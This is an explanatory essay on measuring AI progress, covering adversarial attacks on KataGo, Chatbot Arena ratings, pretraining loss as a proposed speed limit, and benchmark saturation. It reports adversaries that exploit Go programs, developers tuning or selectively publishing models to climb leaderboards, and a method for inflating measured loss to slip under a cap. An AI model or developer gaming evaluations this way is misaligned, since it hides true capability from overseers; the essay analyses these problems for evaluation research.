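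*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the later KataGo networks, which had trained on attack positions for longer. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

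| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from several adversaries. The 91% in the first row came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The others used variants of the ring attack whose differences a human player would barely notice. Since a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, where a program trains only against opponents that play as it does.

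The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. They think a program trained on enough varied attacks might become fully robust. But the nine-round KataGo had beaten every earlier adversary in the series, and anyone who judged it by those results would have thought the problem was solved.

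### Ratings from votes between chatbots

No rules decide which of two chatbots has won, so the best-known ranking relies on people's votes. Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a visitor to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which uses the same kind of formula as Elo but fits all the results at once.

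A model that won every vote would please Arena's visitors as much as possible, but its answers could still be false, since a visitor may not know whether they are true. The votes can also form cycles, even when every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then each model beats one rival with two-thirds of the votes and loses to the other by the same margin. All three get the same rating, although no voter thinks they are equally good.

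Developers can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, its answers were longer, more engaging and full of emojis, and users soon noticed that the version Meta released to the public didn't write like that. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the ranking and promised to change their rules.

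Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A few companies had tested many private versions of their models on the site, 27 in one case, and published only the scores they liked. They argued that this selective publication biased the ranking.

Arena replied that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also disputed the size of the effect. The critics had used a simulation to illustrate a gain of more than 100 points, and Arena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a provider that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that fresh votes would shrink this gain towards zero.

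The two figures measure different things. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each rating by a typical 10 points, the luckiest version will look about 20 points better than it is. New votes will remove this error, as Arena says. If the versions really differ in how much voters like them, by a typical 50 points, the best of the 27 will be about 100 points above the average one, and new votes will confirm its lead. Arena regards such a gain as a real improvement, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is fair if voters' preferences are the goal, but if the goal is accurate or useful answers, choosing by votes may favour the version with the most appealing style.

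The Decoder reported that the critics wanted Arena to keep the scores of all tested versions visible, limit how many a provider could submit at once, show models to voters more evenly and document removals. Arena has adopted some of these changes. Under its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, and a provider that offers a model on the site shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical. But providers may still test several versions privately and receive the results privately. Although new votes correct for a lucky score, the public can't see how many versions a provider tried before choosing the one that voters liked.

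## Does a lower prediction loss mean that a language model is nearing general ability?

Measuring prediction loss requires no opponents or voters. Any text can serve as the test, and the right answer is always the token that the author wrote next. *Pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, directly trains the model to lower this loss on a huge collection of text.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate prediction loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If the probability is 25%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If it is 50%, the loss is 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average over every token in the test text. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of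 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Models' losses per token are comparable only if the models predict the same text, split into tokens the same way. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as one token and has a loss of 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has an average loss of 0.69, even though it predicts the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token looks lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem.

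### The scaling law and its floor

Loss became a popular measure of progress partly because it is so predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third with more training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text.

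The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to two imaginary larger ones.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.993 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 0.062 |

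Training a language model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computing power. Each such step halves the gap between the model's prediction loss and the minimum possible loss, so the loss approaches that minimum without reaching it.

Small differences in loss can matter a lot. Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same computing power to train, and their calculated losses differ by less than 3%, but Chinchilla answered 67.5% of MMLU exam questions correctly and Gopher 60%. The percentage difference in loss looks small because most of each loss is a floor that no model can get below.

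The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. If a story reports the roll of a fair die, the best possible prediction gives each number a probability of one sixth, and its average loss is ln 6, or about 1.79. Other tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, are almost certain. *E* is the lowest possible loss, averaged over all tokens.

Nobody has observed the floor. Researchers estimate it by extending a curve beyond the largest models they have trained, so the estimate depends on how they fit the curve. When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' data, they got a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. That change of about 0.13 is more than half of Chinchilla's estimated distance from the floor. Each kind of text also has its own floor. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 were around 0.9 even for its older models, because OpenAI measured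 them on its own code.

### What a model at the floor could do

A model with the lowest possible prediction loss on all human writing would have abilities that no person has. For example, an author can multiply two large prime numbers and write the product before the primes. The product determines which primes come next, so a perfect predictor would have to factor it.

People are poor at predicting the next token. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter. From their guesses he estimated that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information once the reader has seen the previous hundred letters. At that time people were the best predictors of English available. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with language models in two experiments.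 People did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3, both at naming the next token and at judging probabilities.

That small model was far worse than people at reasoning and at writing anything useful. Language models therefore passed human level on this metric long before they could do most of what people do with language, so human-level loss is not a sign of human-level ability. The lowest possible loss is far below the human level. Useful abilities appear somewhere above that minimum, but we can't tell where from the loss alone.

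The lowest possible loss also doesn't fully match the goal of general ability, because a good predictor has to predict mistakes. Suppose that 80% of pupils get a sum right and the rest all make the same error. A model that predicts the pupils accurately, giving 80% to the right answer and 20% to the wrong one, has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives 99% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong one would be more useful for doing sums, but its loss is higher, at 0.93.

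Finally, the loss is an average over all tokens, so it gives little weight to rare skills. If one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and a model learns to raise that token's probability from 1% to 90%, the loss falls by only 0.00045. Raising the probability of every correct token by 3%, say from 40% to 41.2%, lowers the loss about 65 times as much, so someone reading the loss curve would notice this improvement but miss the gain in reasoning.

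### Pachocki's case for loss

Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks loss is the best single measure of progress. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Compression and prediction are equivalent. If a model gives a token a probability of 25%, a program using that model can store the token in two bits, because −log₂ 0.25 is 2. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file. To compress a physics textbook well, a model must use the regularities in the text, including the physics. Pachocki infers that better compression brings better general understanding and new abilities, even ones nobody specifically trained for.

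Loss has an advantage over most benchmarks because nobody has to decide in advance which abilities matter, and a model that has mastered all the easy text can still improve on the hard text. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses and proposed that AI companies use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

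In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as the loss on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. That is about one bit per token, or a typical probability of 50% for the right token. He adds that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. This limits what the metric can show about general ability, because a developer can forecast a future model's loss without being able to forecast what the model will do.

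Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four other difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged in the post: losses are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from tests that people can act on, they ignore advances outside pretraining, and the floor is unknown. Nobody can therefore say whether a loss of 0.69 on that code is most of the way to the floor or barely half.

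### A faster fall in 2026

Within days, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the published losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed set of OpenAI code that was kept out of training. It fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.2 would take about nine years at the first rate and about fifteen months at the second.

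The old scaling law predicts that the loss will fall by less each year if computing power grows by the same percentage each year and the method stays the same, because the distance to the floor shrinks by a constant fraction. An accelerating fall therefore means that OpenAI was adding resources faster than before, had found better methods or data, or both.

The break may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after a slow start. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power for larger training runs. If so, it would be a mistake to extend the steep line far.

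Anthropic's losses offer a partial check. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as one would expect if gw's explanation is right. The report also gives a wider range for OpenAI's speed-up, from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

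The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it could distort the early part of the curve but wouldn't by itself explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. OpenAI has also said that its test set is small.

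Even if the acceleration is entirely real, ability doesn't necessarily grow seven times as fast when loss falls seven times as fast. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly, so equal changes in reaction time need not correspond to equal changes in intelligence.

*Capability indexes*, which combine results from many benchmarks into one number, show no such break in 2026. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how much use they make of many tokens, for instance by working through a problem before answering. Benchmark scores depend on both skills, but loss measures only the first.

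Capabilities had also improved earlier with little change in loss. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that one such capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models were responsible. Yet Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss alone would therefore have suggested little progress in a period when OpenAI's models improved enormously.

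### Kaplan's answer

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve and a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most relevant here is that loss doesn't depend on *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

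Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models. The table shows their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The approximate losses come from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
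| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses, but oaoage gives them index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

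Reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities without changing its reported prediction loss, because companies measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins. For example, a pretrained model might solve a certain kind of problem in only one attempt out of ten. It has the necessary knowledge but usually starts with a wrong approach, as many of the writers it learned from would. Training that rewards correct answers might raise its success rate to eight in ten, while the reported loss would stay the same.

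This training also teaches models to write out their working. Most published texts give a finished answer and omit the false starts, so a model that only imitates them must often produce a hard answer in one step. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of small, fairly easy steps and check them as it goes. Its builders want it to reach the right answer, but pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text at a much earlier stage of training.

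The table also contains some evidence for Pachocki's view. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 uses the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. This is what one would expect if loss predicts ability among models whose later training is similar, though two models are too few to establish a rule. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss and a significantly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

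### How to make the loss look worse

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could manipulate the measured loss. Developers who game a metric usually want a better score, but a limit on how low the loss may go would give them a reason to seek a worse one, which is much easier to get. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that changes to the training method could raise the measured loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

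Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. If a developer instead made the model give tokens containing a Z a hundredth of their proper probability, and one token in 200 contained a Z, the average loss would rise by ln 100 / 200, or 0.023. That would cancel a year of OpenAI's progress at the pre-2026 rate, but users would notice only a slightly odd vocabulary.

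His third objection is that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also use the wait to find better training methods. Either way, a rule that held the loss steady would weaken the connection between loss and ability that justified the rule. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues consider a limit on loss worthwhile but weaker than other proposals for slowing development.

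### How well loss predicts scores on tasks

Many researchers have tried to predict a model's score on a particular task from its loss, usually by fitting a curve to small models and extending it to larger ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Thresholds, such as the one Du and colleagues found at a loss of about 2.2, are one obstacle to prediction.

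Average scores over many tasks vary more regularly with loss than scores on single tasks, because the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel. In November 2026 Ivanov tested this on 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each pretrained model on web pages, code and other text, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. A simple formula based on this loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. The kind of text made little difference, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only a growing emphasis on code.

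The release date was an important part of that formula. Among models with equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' private models, which is far from certain. A cap would also push developers to work harder on other improvements, so progress that doesn't depend on loss might speed up.

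Loss is a good measure of how much a model has learned from text in pretraining. It allows a fair ranking of pretrained models on the same test, and it helps forecast the overall ability of models that are then trained further in similar ways. It doesn't measure how well a finished model reasons at length, uses tools or completes a job, and it is a poor predictor of when a particular skill will appear.

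A falling loss is evidence that pretraining still works, and Raschka says OpenAI's chart confirms that it does. We could use the loss to judge how close a model is to general ability only if we knew which abilities correspond to which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted the loss at which any capability would appear. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would test the link between loss and general ability if it came with a list of what models in that range should be able to do.

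## What does a saturated benchmark leave out?

Nobody knows the lowest possible prediction loss, and no model has reached it. But tests made of questions have a known maximum score, and language models have come close to it on many of them within a few years. The same high score could mean that the models have mastered the ability a test is named after, or that the test lacks the cases they still get wrong.

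### How to measure saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* if the best models score near the ceiling and chance could explain the differences between their scores. If chance could explain the differences but the scores are well below the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*. For example, a hard exam has stagnated if the best five models all score about 40%, and a new kind of model might still score clearly higher.

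The researchers measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. It depends on the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of test items *n*. They first estimate how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

The index compares the actual gap with this standard error:

*S* = exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₅)² / SE²)

The index is 1 if the best and fifth-best models have equal scores, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Suppose the best model scores 0.95, the fifth-best scores 0.93, and the test has 10,000 items. The standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0651)/100), or 0.034. The gap of 0.02 is about 0.6 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.36), or 0.70. This is just enough to count as high saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues define as 0.7 and above.

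That result is odd, because the best model made 500 mistakes and the fifth-best made 700, a difference far too large to be luck. The usual formula for the standard error divides by *n* instead of √*n*, which would make the gap about six standard errors and the index practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise have dominated the results. When they tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular benchmark can still distinguish between two models.

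The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The researchers estimate the ceiling from the best score so far, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%.

Subject to those cautions, Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks, and an index of at least 0.9 in 14 of them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so each got between four and nine problems wrong.

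A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation among the properties examined together. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although that trend, taken alone, could be due to chance. The effect of size is partly built into the formula for the saturation index. Scores of 0.95 and 0.93 give an index of 0.97 on a test with 100 items, but 0.03 on a test with a million.

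Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. A plausible explanation is that developers who can't see the questions can still learn what kind to expect and train their models on similar ones. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones. Expert-written benchmarks saturated somewhat less than others of similar age.

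### How hard cases go missing

Suppose an insurance company wants a program to settle claims, and an engineer builds a test from the company's archive. To make scoring easy, the engineer keeps claims that ended in a payout, which a computer can compare with the program's answer, and drops those that ended in a negotiated agreement. Each item needs one agreed answer, so the engineer also drops claims on which two assessors disagreed. The engineer leaves out claims that make sense only after reading years of letters, because they need too much context, and claims that are still in court or exist only on paper, because collecting them would take months.

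Each of these decisions is sensible, and none is meant to make the test easy. But routine claims will usually meet all four requirements, while disputed, complicated or unusual claims are likely to fail at least one.

Real benchmark builders make similar choices. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. About 39% took at least some items from readily available material. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks, which is the simplest way to include hard cases in their proper proportion. Fewer than a third compared their results with a more realistic setting.

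Now suppose that the insurer's test covers the easier 80% of claims. The program gets all of these right but only 5% of the others. Its test score is 100%, and the share of all claims that it settles correctly is

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81

If claims arrive in random order, the chance that it settles ten in a row correctly is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. The table shows what happens if later versions improve on the claims that the test leaves out.

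| Success on the omitted claims | Test score | Success on all claims | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The test can't measure any of this progress. A manager who watched only the score would think development had finished with the first version, and might cancel the work that led to the third.

Even 81% may exaggerate how much of the job the program does. If a routine claim takes an assessor six minutes and a difficult one takes an hour, 100 claims take 28 hours, and the program does nine hours of that work, or 32%. The test also doesn't measure whether the program can recognise a difficult claim and pass it to a person. If it can't, someone has to check all 100 claims, and the company may not save those nine hours.

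Combining results from many benchmarks, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* does, reduces the effect of flaws that vary from test to test, such as errors in the answer keys, because they tend to cancel out. But it can't make up for cases that every test leaves out. If ten insurers build their tests from their own archives in the same way, the average score will still be 100%.

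### New photographs for ImageNet

Researchers can find out how much an omission matters by building a new test that restores some of the missing cases. One of the best-known attempts concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class of object, showed them to several paid workers, and kept those that a convincing majority accepted as examples of the class. This removed many wrong pictures, but also correct ones that were hard to recognise. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), cheap collection and labelling left ImageNet with too many iconic views of single objects.

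Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The photographs came from Flickr, one of the original sources, and from about the same years. Every network they tested did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. When they counted a network as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses, the best score fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

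The ranking of the networks hardly changed on the new photographs, and each point gained on the old ones went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set, which they had been using for years, recent networks should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old. The networks had therefore really improved, although their accuracy depended on the test set.

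Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of photographs to see how much the results depended on which photographs they chose. They checked all the labels by hand and varied only how often crowd workers had accepted the photographs as matching their labels.

| Ten photographs per class, chosen from | Average share of workers who accepted them | Change in accuracy from the old test |
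|---|---|---|
| Those that most workers accepted | 93% | +2.1 points |
| Those that at least 70% of workers accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| A mixture meant to match the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |

The choice of photographs changed the average score by 14 points, about as much as the difference between the best and worst networks of this type since AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Removing the harder photographs could have raised scores as much as several years of research did.

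The mixture meant to match the old test was harder than intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced this to luck in the workers' judgements. If you toss many fair coins ten times each and keep the few that land heads every time, their results match those of two-headed coins, but they will land tails half the time in later tosses. About ten workers had judged each photograph, so a high acceptance rate could also be partly luck. This was more likely for the new photographs, which came from an unsorted pool of mostly poor examples of their class, than for ImageNet pictures with the same rate, which workers had already screened.

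When 40 workers judged each photograph, they accepted 85.2% of the old ones on average and 80.7% of the new ones. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues accounted for all but 3.6 of the original 11.7 points, give or take 1.5. Most of the drop therefore came from a larger share of hard photographs in the new set.

The scoring rule may explain part of the rest. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 networks and found that the gap between the old and new photographs narrowed noticeably when any valid label counted as correct, not only the official one. For example, one photograph labeled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone.

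Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all the original test photographs and found that a third had more than one valid label, apart from the roughly 12% whose original label was wrong. They had planned to label every visible object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, and people could recognise them only by zooming in and considering the rest of the scene. The labels depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. The new labels therefore still leave out the hardest objects.

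### The Winograd schemas

In 2010, the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on pairs of nearly identical sentences. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one sentence and too small in the other. A reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. As with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, grammar doesn't settle the meaning, and the reader needs to know something about objects and containers. These pairs are called *Winograd schemas* after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. Guessing scores 50%, and people score around 95%.

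*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI programs came to score highly on the test. In a 2016 competition, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of similar questions from books and newspapers. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the main set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding". Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, concluded that Hofstadter was right. Models that chose the correct answer often couldn't explain it correctly, or even pick a correct explanation from a list.

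The format was partly to blame. The two sentences in a pair may differ by only a word or two, both must sound natural, and readers must not be able to guess the answer from which words often appear together. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, produced about three an hour, and many promising ideas couldn't be made to fit these rules. The team liked one sentence from a children's novel, in which a mother sits down beside a girl called Sarah: "Gently she stroked her hair and let the child weep." To work out who "she" is, a reader must understand how parents comfort children. But the team couldn't easily find a small change that would make "she" refer to Sarah, so the sentence couldn't be used to test that knowledge in a Winograd schema. A few hundred schemas were also too few to cover the many areas of common sense.

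Some of the schemas that did fit were too easy. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer "the roof" just because people often write about repairing roofs. Other researchers found that such associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences.

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to build a larger set without these clues. Paid workers wrote about 77,000 questions, and other workers checked them and rejected about a third. The researchers then used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and repeatedly trained simple classifiers to guess the answers from those numbers. They removed questions that the classifiers answered correctly too reliably, since a program could probably answer them from a superficial pattern. About 12,000 questions remained.

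The best model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, while people scored 94.0%. The model needed about 41,000 training questions to reach that score. With only 800, it scored 59.4%, not far above guessing. The record of 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas also came from a model first trained on WinoGrande. Much of the models' apparent common sense in 2019 therefore came from training on questions of the same form.

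The harder test stayed difficult for longer, but Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report in *WinoWhat* that GPT-4 had already scored 87.5% on it in 2023. They also reworded the questions so that the missing word came at the end. All ten models they tested did worse on the reworded questions, and the largest Llama 2 model dropped from 78% to 70%. They found little evidence that memorisation of the original questions explained the drop. However, the rewording also changed how they calculated the models' answers, which could account for some of it. The models tested date from 2022 to 2024.

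Current models easily handle everyday sentences like the one about the trophy, however they are worded. The critics were right that the systems of 2019 lacked general common sense, but later language models acquired much more of it through larger-scale training on ordinary text. Flaws in the saturated test made it a poor measure of what models could do at the time, but those flaws didn't indicate what models would be able to do a few years later.

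### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to write questions that would stay difficult for longer. Specialists in many fields wrote its 2,500 questions. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which created the benchmark, rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

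The makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That score isn't directly comparable with the 74.2%, since both the model and the questions differ, but it is far above the scores of early 2025.

These results are strong evidence that the cases a saturated test leaves out are not a permanent barrier. In early 2025, models did well only on easy exams, but within two years they also did well on harder ones. The ImageNet results also support this, since networks that did better on the old photographs also did better on the harder ones.

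The rapid rise also shows that a low score on a deliberately hard test is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. If the insurer replaced its test with one containing only the difficult claims, the program would score 5%, although it settles 81% of all claims correctly. A later version that scored 95% on the new test would settle 99% of all claims correctly, a rise of only 18 percentage points.

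Harder questions still leave out some kinds of cases. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions with short answers that a computer can check, so it excludes work in which experts reasonably disagree or must first find out what the problem is. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score alone would not show that a model could do research independently. A rise from 8% to 74% is good evidence that models will also improve quickly on the next set of difficult exam questions, but weaker evidence about tasks that no exam of this kind can contain.

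### When saturation does mean mastery

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't bad in itself. If a test validly measures a clearly defined ability, models that reach its ceiling may have learned to do the task. This explanation is most convincing when the task is narrow enough for the test to fairly sample everything users will ask for.

Suppose a post office wants a machine to read the postcodes on envelopes. It takes 1,000 envelopes at random from the day's mail, including smudged and badly written ones, and several people check each address and agree on its postcode. If the machine reads all 1,000 correctly, its true success rate on such mail is very probably above 99.7%, because a less accurate machine would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. Its chance of reading ten in a row correctly is then at least 97%. The perfect score is good evidence of mastery because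 hard envelopes were as likely to be picked as easy ones.

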